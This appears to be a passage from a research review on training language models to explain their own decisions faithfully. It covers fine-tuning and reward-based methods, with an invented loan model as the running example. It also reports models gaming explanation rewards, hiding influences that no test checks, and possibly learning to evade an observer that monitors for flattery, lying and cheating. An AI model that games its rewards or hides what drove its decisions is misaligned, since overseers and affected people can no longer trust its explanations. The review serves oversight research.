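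In the income data, education and occupation had the highest relative risks, while those for race, sex and age were near 1. The paper reports the relative risk for education as about 1.4 in the main text but 1.60 in a figure caption and the appendix, and it reports both about 1.25 and 1.29 for occupation. With either set of figures, changes in education and occupation went with more misleading explanations. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy had a relative risk of 1.83. The degree of malignancy influenced the models' answers most, but its relative risk was near 1.

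Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect difficulty in explaining relevant factors rather than an attempt to hide social bias. The evidence for this is limited because the two inputs in a pair always differ, so if race stays the same, another feature has changed. A relative risk of 1 therefore means that explanations were misleading about as often when race changed as when only other features did. It doesn't mean that the explanations were accurate about the influence of race, and an average could hide a few cases in which race was decisive.

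### Newer models and developers' own tests

The newest models in these size comparisons are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations. Teofili and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but only on how well it scored the importance of fields and words in database records. NSG showed no clear trend among the commercial models, so the results for older models give little reason to assume that their successors are better.

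Developers' reports may not fill this gap. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated evaluation for the faithfulness of the model's reasoning, which is a different question from whether the model's later explanations are accurate. Mayne and colleagues have since measured an NSG of 33.8 percent for the same model, so developers could now publish a comparable figure for explanations. Mayne and colleagues caution that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

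## Training on examples of faithful explanations

Developers usually teach a model a skill by supervised fine-tuning. They collect examples of good replies and adjust the model until it is more likely to produce them. Examples of faithful explanations are hard to find because people can recognize a good explanation of a loan refusal but can't tell whether it is faithful. An expert who read the invented application would write "The income is too low", and training on that sentence would reinforce the model's false explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* points out that an example that is right for one model may be wrong for another, or for the same model later in its training.

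Most researchers therefore build examples from the model's own behavior. They change an input, record the effect on the answer, and write an explanation that matches it. Masking the postcode lowers the invented model's refusal probability far more than masking the income does, so the explanation would name the postcode. Plunkett and colleagues could skip this step because they had chosen the weights.

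If a model scores higher after training on faithful explanations, it may have learned about its own decisions, or it may only have learned what kind of reply passes the test. The training may also have changed the answers it is explaining. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats faithful self-explanation as agreement between a model's explanation of its behavior and what it does in another context. Training can produce this agreement by changing either the explanation or the behavior.

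### Answers that follow the explanation

An early method mainly taught models to give answers that fit their explanations. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) wanted to prevent models from contradicting themselves. For example, a model might explain that sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answer that penguins can't. They had GPT-4 read a question and its explanation and write related questions. Anthropic's Claude 2 then answered these in agreement with the explanation, and they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the results. An answer that agrees with the explanation can still be false, as in their illustration, where the new answer is that penguins can fly.

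Precision, measured with a language model as the predictor, rose from 66.7 to 73.3 percent on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1 to 79.4 percent on seven others. Accuracy rose by two or three points in both groups. When Llama 2 wrote its own training data for StrategyQA, precision still improved, but accuracy fell by 5.4 percent.

Claude 2 supplied the new answers, so they don't show how Llama 2 would have answered. Applying the method to the invented loan case would mean taking the explanation "The income is too low", writing an application with an income of 60,000, and training the model to approve it. The explanation might then become true of the new model. The bank might welcome that, but an applicant whom the old model refused would still not know the real reason.

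In one example, the researchers asked Llama 2 whether one superhero film came out after another. Its explanation, which gave the two release years, was essentially the same before and after training. The explanation's precision still rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the trained model answered related questions in line with it. In another example, the explanation itself improved. Before training, it had claimed that TV shows are typically cancelled after three seasons.

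To find out which kind of change matters more, a tester could combine the old and new models' explanations and answers in all four ways. Results for the invented loan model might look like this:

| Explanations from | Decisions from | Precision (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 60% |
| Trained model | Original model | 62% |
| Original model | Trained model | 88% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 90% |

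Here the explanations hardly improved, and nearly all of the gain came from decisions that moved toward them.

### One influential word

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* built its examples from the explained model's own behavior. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka did this for two Tulu 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, as follows:

1. The model classifies a text.
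2. The researchers mask each word in turn and find the one whose absence lowers the probability of the classification most.
3. That word becomes the target for a word list, and the text with the word masked becomes the target for a redaction.
4. For an edit, the model fills the gap with a word that should make its second most likely classification very likely.

Nobody has truly faithful explanations to train models on, so the researchers call these training targets "pseudo-faithful", meaning only that they are more likely to pass a faithfulness test. On short posts from Sentiment140, the targets passed 30 to 44 percent of the time, more often than the models' original explanations did.

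They trained each model on 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 from Tulu 2's original training data to preserve its other abilities. The training objective was to make the target explanation more probable, given the text and the model's own classification. These are the percentages of one-word explanations that passed before and after training:

| Form | Model | Short posts | Sentence pairs | News topics |
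|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 7B | 12.0 to 30.0 | 19.9 to 45.7 | 24.8 to 19.9 |
| Word list | 13B | 14.0 to 25.5 | 17.7 to 29.9 | 18.5 to 28.1 |
| Redaction | 7B | 10.2 to 27.1 | 24.4 to 35.5 | 23.7 to 32.3 |
| Redaction | 13B | 11.0 to 20.4 | 31.7 to 30.6 | 14.9 to 26.5 |
| Edit | 7B | 17.3 to 24.1 | 7.6 to 17.0 | 8.7 to 24.9 |
| Edit | 13B | 30.3 to 59.5 | 24.3 to 19.2 | 4.9 to 41.7 |

The rate rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Training instead on the correct classifications mostly left the rate unchanged or lowered it, so extra practice on the tasks can't explain the gains.

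Some of the improvement carried over to other forms of explanation. For example, the 13B model trained only on word lists for short posts also wrote better redactions and edits for those posts. This suggests the model did more than learn a narrow trick, since an edit requires writing a new sentence that contradicts the classification, not just copying a word from the text. Transfer to other tasks was less reliable. The same model's word lists passed 7.2 points more often on sentence pairs and 4.4 points more often on news topics, but redactions and edits did not improve consistently on new tasks.

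The researchers also checked whether the model had learned a fixed vocabulary. After training on short posts, its successful word lists often contained "not", "hate" and "love". On news topics, they contained words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". So the model had not memorized one set of words, but a person would probably choose these words too. A more informative control would train the 13B model on words that influenced the 7B model, then test it on its own decisions. If it did as well as when trained on words that influenced its own decisions, it would have learned which words are usually influential rather than which ones influence it in particular.

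The training targeted only the explanations, but the models' answers also changed. The paper reports no significant drop in accuracy, but its table shows large drops in some cases. After training on word lists, accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0 to 53.2 percent for the smaller model and from 81.5 to 59.7 percent for the larger one.

An explanation passes when masking a word changes the answer, so if training makes a model's answers easier to change, more explanations will pass even if the model chooses words no better than before. A tester could check this by masking random words before and after training. On the short posts, 59.5 percent of the larger model's edits passed after training, compared with 43.5 percent of the edits it had learned from. The model may have found better replacement words, or its answers may have become easier to change. The scores also leave out responses that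 broke the format rules, so the samples before and after training may differ.

### Choosing between explanations

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues didn't write the target explanations. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answer multiple-choice questions and explain each answer five times. For every answer and explanation, they used an attribution method to calculate how much each input word had influenced it. They then ranked the explanations by how closely the order of influence matched the order for the answer. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

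rank correlation = 1 − [6 × sum of (difference in rank)²] / [m(m² − 1)]

Here *m* is the number of words. Suppose the invented loan model's refusal depends most on the postcode, then the income, then the job:

| | Postcode | Income | Job | Rank correlation with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| "The neighborhood is too risky." | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "The income is too low." | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

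The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-ranked explanations and used direct preference optimization, which trains the model to make the better explanation more probable relative to the worse one. Including the worse explanation was necessary, since the average correlation on ECQA fell from 0.182 to 0.107 when they fine-tuned the 8B model only on the best explanations.

They also tested the trained model's explanations against the original model's answers, which is one of the four combinations in the earlier precision table. With LIME as the attribution method, the average correlations were:

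| Model and dataset | Before training | Original answers, trained explanations | Trained answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

Nearly all of the 8B model's improvement remained when the original model gave the answers, so the explanations must have changed. Most of the 3B model's improvement disappeared. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percent, but a model can give the same answer for different reasons. Comparing the attributions for questions that the original and trained models answered identically would show whether training had changed what the answers depended on.

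The gains were small in absolute terms and negligible in a check on Qwen 2.5 7B. They carried over to two other question datasets, where the average correlation rose by about 10 to 14 percent when the trained model both answered and explained. However, the gains did not transfer between attribution methods, as models trained with a gradient method showed little or no gain when the researchers tested them with LIME.

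The researchers conclude that LIME and the gradient method measure different kinds of influence. They report that the two methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20 percent of the time, and that their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. They call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings would produce the same figures. A model trained on one method's rankings may therefore have learned little that would count as faithful under the other.

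The researchers argue that the model did not exploit quirks of LIME, because a second similarity measure, not used in training, also improved. However, both measures compare the same LIME scores, so any quirks would affect both. Like CC-SHAP, the method can also favor a false denial such as "The postcode played no part", because the postcode may strongly influence the denial's wording.

### Predicting the effect of a hint

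In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give explanations that a tester can check directly. They added hints such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded a model's answers with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to read the question with the hint and state whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. Roughly half of the answers changed, so the copy couldn't do well by always predicting the same outcome.

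They trained only the copy, and the original supplied all the answers, so the score can't rise because the answers changed to match the explanations. The disadvantage is that the model explaining a decision is no longer quite the model that made it. A bank using this method would use the original to make decisions and the copy to explain them.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers trained copies of Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict themselves and each other. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be:

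| Trained explainer | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 83.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 63.8 |

Llama's copy predicted Llama better than Qwen's copy did, and Qwen's copy predicted Qwen better than Llama's did, so the result is not simply due to one model being better at the task. Without training, the two models predicted themselves correctly only 8.9 and 8.1 percent of the time. Untrained Qwen nearly always denied that the hint mattered, predicting a change just 8.6 percent of the time.

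Training clearly taught the models more than a format, because both explainers learned the same format, yet each did better when explaining itself. But this advantage may come from shared knowledge rather than insight into how the hint worked. A copy of Qwen has the same knowledge and misconceptions as Qwen, so it can predict Qwen's answer without the hint by answering the question itself.

A stricter control would use two versions of Qwen that give the same answers without hints but differ in how readily they follow hints. If each version's copy predicted its own original better than it predicted the other original, shared knowledge of the questions couldn't explain the difference.

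### Keeping up with a changing model

If the same model both decides and explains, its training labels can go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this to test whether a model had merely learned its labels. They trained Qwen 3 8B on labels describing its original behavior, then compared its explanations with its behavior before and after training. Their training objective was:

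loss = error on the explanation labels + λ × change in the model's answers

The second term measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their original values, and λ sets the penalty for moving them. With λ at 1, some answers still changed. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations usually matched the new behavior:

| Task | Explanations that matched the new behavior |
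|---|---|
| Would removing a hint change the answer? | 79% |
| Would the verdict on a personal dispute change if the story were told in another person? | 82% |
| Would the model's refusal depend on the user's stated role? | 63% |

If a model had only memorized its labels, its explanations would have matched its old behavior. With λ at 0, the models' answers changed more, and their explanations matched the old behavior better than the new. In the hint task, a λ of about 0.005 was enough to make the explanations match the new behavior better.

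The researchers then looked for a mechanism shared by the model's answers and explanations by copying internal activity from one prompt into another. When this shifted the answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it.

These results link explanations to answers but don't show which follows the other. Guo and colleagues also trained models on additional data that changed the models' behavior, without updating the explanation labels. The explanations changed to match the new behavior, which is better evidence that explanations can follow decisions. A bank could run the same check by training its loan model to ignore postcodes while leaving the old explanation labels in place. If the model still gave the postcode as a reason, it would probably have learned to reproduce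 the labels rather than to describe its current decisions.

The labels may also be easier to reuse than they first appear. Guo and colleagues found that labels from a different model family could work if the two models behaved similarly enough. Reusing labels would make training cheaper, but a bank would still have to check that its model behaves like the one the labels came from, especially where it has an unusual rule.

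### From predictions to explanations

In the hint tasks, the tester names the possible cause. Similarly, an applicant would have to suspect their postcode mattered before asking the invented loan model whether a different one would change the decision. A free-text explanation is more useful because it can reveal a cause nobody thought to ask about.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no to whether various kinds of edit to real conversations would change their behavior. The training improved predictions about new cases, including prompts from another source, and also helped on the hint task, which was not part of the training. This transfer is broader than earlier work had reported. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

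Training on free-text explanations gave mixed results. The task is harder than answering yes-or-no questions, and the training examples were less reliable. The yes-or-no labels came from measured changes in behavior, while an investigating model wrote the explanations, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete.

A model can also learn to predict what influences its decisions without learning to mention it in its explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, supervised fine-tuning raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. But when asked to explain their decisions, the same models still had trouble naming the factors they had correctly identified. For example, a loan model might correctly answer that a different postcode would change its decision, then explain the refusal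 by citing the applicant's income.

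## Rewarding explanations that match the model's behavior

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score explanations, not the examples of correct explanations that supervised fine-tuning needs. The model writes several explanations of the same decision, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the bank can check whether the invented loan model's explanations match its behavior, nobody has to write a faithful explanation of the model's refusal in advance.

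Rewards suit this problem because a program can recompute them by resubmitting the applications to the current model, while prepared examples can go out of date as the model changes. Recomputing the reward at every step takes a lot of computation, and researchers have not always done it.

### A reward for mentioning what mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues turned the insertion test into a reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with two kinds of insertion. One was a random word such as "robustly", and the other was an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", which always favored a wrong answer. The procedure was:

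1. The model answers a question with and without the insertion, in separate conversations. If the answers differ, the insertion counts as influential.
2. The model receives the question with the insertion, followed by its own answer, and writes 16 explanations.
3. A program searches each explanation for the inserted word or for the source of the opinion, such as "teacher".
4. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise.
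5. Training raises the probability of explanations that scored above the average for that question.

The answer comes before the explanation, so this trains post-hoc explanations. Suppose the bank adds "My colleague thinks you should approve this" to invented applications that the loan model would otherwise refuse:

| Decision with the insertion | Invented explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | "Your colleague's support tipped the balance." | 1 |
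| Approve | "The applicant has a steady job." | 0 |
| Refuse | "Your colleague is too optimistic about this income." | 0 |
| Refuse | "The income is too low." | 1 |

The last explanation earns the full reward even if the postcode decided the refusal, because the reward depends only on the insertion.

Half of the insertions that Cheah and colleagues used are influential, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets an average reward of 0.5. If only a tenth were influential, a model that never mentioned them would get 0.9. Influential opinions may be hard to collect for newer models, because Mayne and colleagues report that these models largely ignore planted hints. Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding explanations for helping predictors anticipate the model's behavior instead.

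### What the two models learned

Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, rose for both models when the researchers tested them on the kind of insertion used in training. The new tasks in the table are StrategyQA and ComVE, which the researchers kept out of training:

| Insertion | Model | Familiar tasks, before and after | New tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 to 0.54 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
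| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 to 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.69 |

The paper emphasizes the score of 0.69 on new tasks, but only Qwen with opinions came close. With random words, neither model clearly improved on new tasks.

One possible reason is that opinions allow a shortcut. Since they always favor a wrong answer, a model that agrees with one has probably changed its answer because of it. The model could earn most of the reward by mentioning the opinion whenever it matches the answer, which an outsider could do equally well. Random words don't provide this clue. A tester could check for the shortcut by including opinions that favor the answer the model would have given anyway.

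Supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, taught the models only to predict influence. The paper's highest correlation for those predictions was 0.66, but this figure is uncertain. The paper's table gives Llama's best score on random words to the version trained on opinions, so two rows may be swapped. Qwen's scores don't have this problem. They were 0.55 on random words and 0.59 on opinions, and they fell to 0.12 and 0.13 on new tasks.

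Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. In the paper's table, Llama scored 0.057 on opinions after training on random words, compared with 0.038 before training. The text gives the score after training as 0.178 and suggests that Llama may have learned a general rule about disclosing influences, but in the table 0.178 is the score on random words after training on opinions. The evidence for a general rule is therefore weak.

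### Earning the reward without explaining better

Cheah and colleagues checked whether models gamed the reward by scoring well without doing what it was meant to encourage. A model could copy long parts of the question to make sure it mentions the insertion, or write less to avoid mentioning it by accident. The researchers found no significant increase in copying, but explanations did become shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion. They call this a "risk-averse" strategy and warn that short explanations may leave out context that people need.

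The search for mentions leaves other loopholes. In one example, a colleague's opinion changed Qwen's answer about whether a cyclist was fixing his bike. After training, Qwen explained that the text gave no information about repairs, then added that the colleague's answer was correct. This explanation earned the full reward, but a reader would think Qwen had reached the answer independently.

The search can also miss a good explanation. When the word "smilingly" changed an answer, the untrained Qwen wrote that the original sentence did not mention smiling. This explanation scored 0 because it did not contain the exact word. A version trained on opinions wrote "smilingly" and scored 1. Part of the rise in Phi-CCT could therefore come from models learning to repeat inserted words exactly. Having people or another model judge a sample of explanations from before and after training would show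 how much of the rise this accounts for.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps a predictor

A reward can be based on prediction instead of a search for particular words. Hase and Potts (2026) used such a reward to train chain of thought in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to a question and had the model reason and answer. Another language model read the question, hint, reasoning and answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was right, the reasoning counted as faithful.

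The predictor also guessed without seeing the reasoning, which showed whether the reasoning had helped or misled it. Training gave more weight to cases where it had done either. When the reasoning failed, an untrained copy of the model rewrote it until the predictor guessed correctly, up to ten times. Training then made the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Hase and Potts ran up to six rounds and collected new answers from the current model before each one, so the reward reflected changes in the model's behavior.

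Accuracy would be a poor measure of success here. If a hint changes 100 of 1,000 decisions, a predictor that never suspects the hint is right 90 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, or G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers identified × share of other answers correctly cleared)

The predictor that always labels answers as uninfluenced by the hint has a G-mean of 0. One that correctly labels 80 of the 100 influenced answers and 810 of the 900 uninfluenced answers has a G-mean of √(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85.

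Training raised the G-mean of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, the predictor identified 12 percent of influenced answers before training and 87 percent afterward, with false alarms below 3 percent. The improvement extended to hints left out of training. Instructions were much less effective. Describing the test to Qwen3 235B raised its G-mean by about 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

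In one example, a woman ate a donut that her husband was saving, and the user suggested that this was morally acceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed, saying the matter was minor. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge her behavior unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. The answer was the same, but the reader could now see that it depended on the user's opinion.

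Much of the improvement came from rewriting, which reached a G-mean of 78 percent in two hours. Reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach the same score. It also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting left the length about the same.

### Weaker results without planted hints

Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions, choosing ones where the predictor had rated the explained model's answer unlikely. The predictor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Reading the reasoning improved the predictor's accuracy on SNLI by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterward, and on questions about justice by 1.5 points before and 3 points afterward. On questions about law and everyday morality, the predictor improved even without the reasoning, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. There was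 no gain on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

Hints may be easier to explain because they appear in the model's input. When the researchers put the hint only in the second question, the trained model had to guess which kind of hint to discuss. Similarly, the invented loan model can state whether it followed a colleague's opinion in the application, but its input doesn't show which of many possible changes an applicant has in mind.

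Training helped little even with visible hints when they argued against an answer, for example by labeling an option incorrect. Qwen3 235B's G-mean rose only from 53 to 57 percent on these hints, compared with 34 to 72 percent on hints that favored an answer. A model trained to disclose one kind of influence may therefore still fail to disclose the opposite kind.

The same reward could score post-hoc explanations, since the predictor can read any text, but the gains may not carry over. In the donut example, the trained model worked out its own answer and then deferred to the user. It wrote this reasoning before answering, so the training may have taught it to decide in the way it described. A post-hoc explanation can't affect the answer, so the model would have to work out afterward what it would have answered without the hint. The experiments by Cheah and colleagues are more direct evidence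 that training can improve post-hoc explanations, at least for planted insertions.

### Finding causes in real conversations

Planted insertions make the cause easy to check but cover few of the influences that matter in practice. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system that looks for the causes of a model's behavior in real conversations. It collects responses to tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior in them. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to find the cause, and a separate judge reviews the evidence. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

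In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt caused a model to turn a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. A tester who inserted random words would be unlikely to find this effect.

These investigations supplied the yes-or-no questions and free-text explanations used for training. The "no" examples were harder to dismiss because they were edits that the investigator had considered promising. This training was supervised, but the experiments can also supply rewards.

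Opus investigated Qwen3 8B, so the smaller model might simply have learned to imitate a stronger one. As a control, the researchers had Qwen3.5 397B investigate itself. After training, both models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no special access to the models' decisions.

Free-text explanations improved less. When the researchers planted hints, the larger Qwen's accuracy in attributing its answers to them rose from 59 to 68 percent, but the smaller Qwen's did not improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, often because they contained confident suggestions for edits that did not have the claimed effect. A reward based on a weak predictor could therefore favor explanations that mislead a more capable reader.

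To test for self-knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but in tests that used planted hints. The results on real conversations suggest that the models learned general patterns in the data that another model could also learn.

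### Rewarding well-calibrated predictions

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE's method to produce rewards. It trained Qwen3.6 27B to answer questions in a separate role, called the observer, about what the same model does in its usual role as an assistant. In one task, the observer estimates the probability that a behavior will occur after an edit. The reward depends on the Brier score:

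Brier score = (estimated probability − measured rate)²

Lower scores earn a larger reward. Suppose the observer estimates that the invented loan model will refuse an application with a new postcode 80 percent of the time, but the model refuses 3 times out of 10. The score is (0.80 − 0.30)² = 0.25. An estimate of 40 percent would score 0.01. This reward discourages the observer from claiming more certainty than it has, unlike a reward for a correct yes or no.

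The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect behavior such as flattering the user, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a real case above a case without the behavior, where guessing would get 0.5. The averages over five evaluations were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
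| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

Reinforcement learning contributed little to the observer's best AUROC, since supervised training alone had reached 0.904. It helped more when the observer reasoned before answering, raising AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, but the observer still scored higher without reasoning.

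The researchers take the low scores of the two larger models as evidence that the observer, unlike the models in the CHIVE experiment, benefits from sharing the assistant's parameters. But both larger models also did worse than the outside model that had no such training, so their scores may partly reflect how well they learned the task, not just what they could know about Qwen. The evaluations used only yes-or-no questions, so they don't show whether the observer can explain a decision in its own words.

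### Changing the decisions to fit

A model could also raise its reward by changing its decisions. Suppose the bank recomputes the reward from the current loan model at every step. The model could learn to ignore colleagues' opinions and never mention them, which would give it a reward of 1 every time. The bank might welcome that, but the same reward applied to debts could favor a model that ignores debts, because a simple decision is easier to explain.

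Cheah and colleagues limited this incentive by measuring influence once, before training, and applying the reward only to the explanation, but the resulting labels may become outdated. Their models' decisions could also drift toward the old labels, which would raise Phi-CCT without improving the explanations. They did not measure how much the decisions changed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If the scores use the original model's decisions, a high score doesn't show that the explanations match the trained model's behavior.

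Hase and Potts recomputed the reward and tried to keep the model's answers steady by also training on its answers to the questions without hints. Even so, giving too much weight to examples where the reasoning helped the predictor could teach the model to follow hints more often, because a hint had changed the answer in most of those examples. They chose a weight of 5, which kept the rate of following hints roughly constant in large models. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

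In the observer experiment, the researchers regularly trained the assistant to stay close to its original responses, but its responses still shifted somewhat. The new assistant also answered questions about its own behavior more accurately, with AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers could not tell whether it had become better at reporting its behavior or had changed its behavior in ways that were easier to detect. Testing only on cases where the old and new assistants behave the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

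### Models with a reason to mislead

In most of these experiments, the model had nothing to gain from hiding an influence. Qwen, for example, loses nothing by reporting that the word "smilingly" changed its answer. But if the bank also rewarded the loan model when compliance staff approved of its explanations, the model would lose that reward by naming the postcode. It could earn both rewards by disclosing the influence of colleagues' opinions, which the bank tests, and leaving out that of the postcode, which the bank doesn't test. Training would favor explanations that satisfied both checks, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

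Planted opinions are also easy to recognize. Cheah and colleagues built theirs from a small set of fixed sentences, so a model could learn to disclose influences only when one of those sentences appears. Testing on causes found in real conversations would make this harder, but would still cover only causes that investigators can find.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* comes closer to the difficult case because it includes lies and cheating, but it did not test models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The observer also shares its parameters with the assistant, and the researchers acknowledge that the assistant's bad tendencies might spread to the observer. They advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer instead of behaving better.
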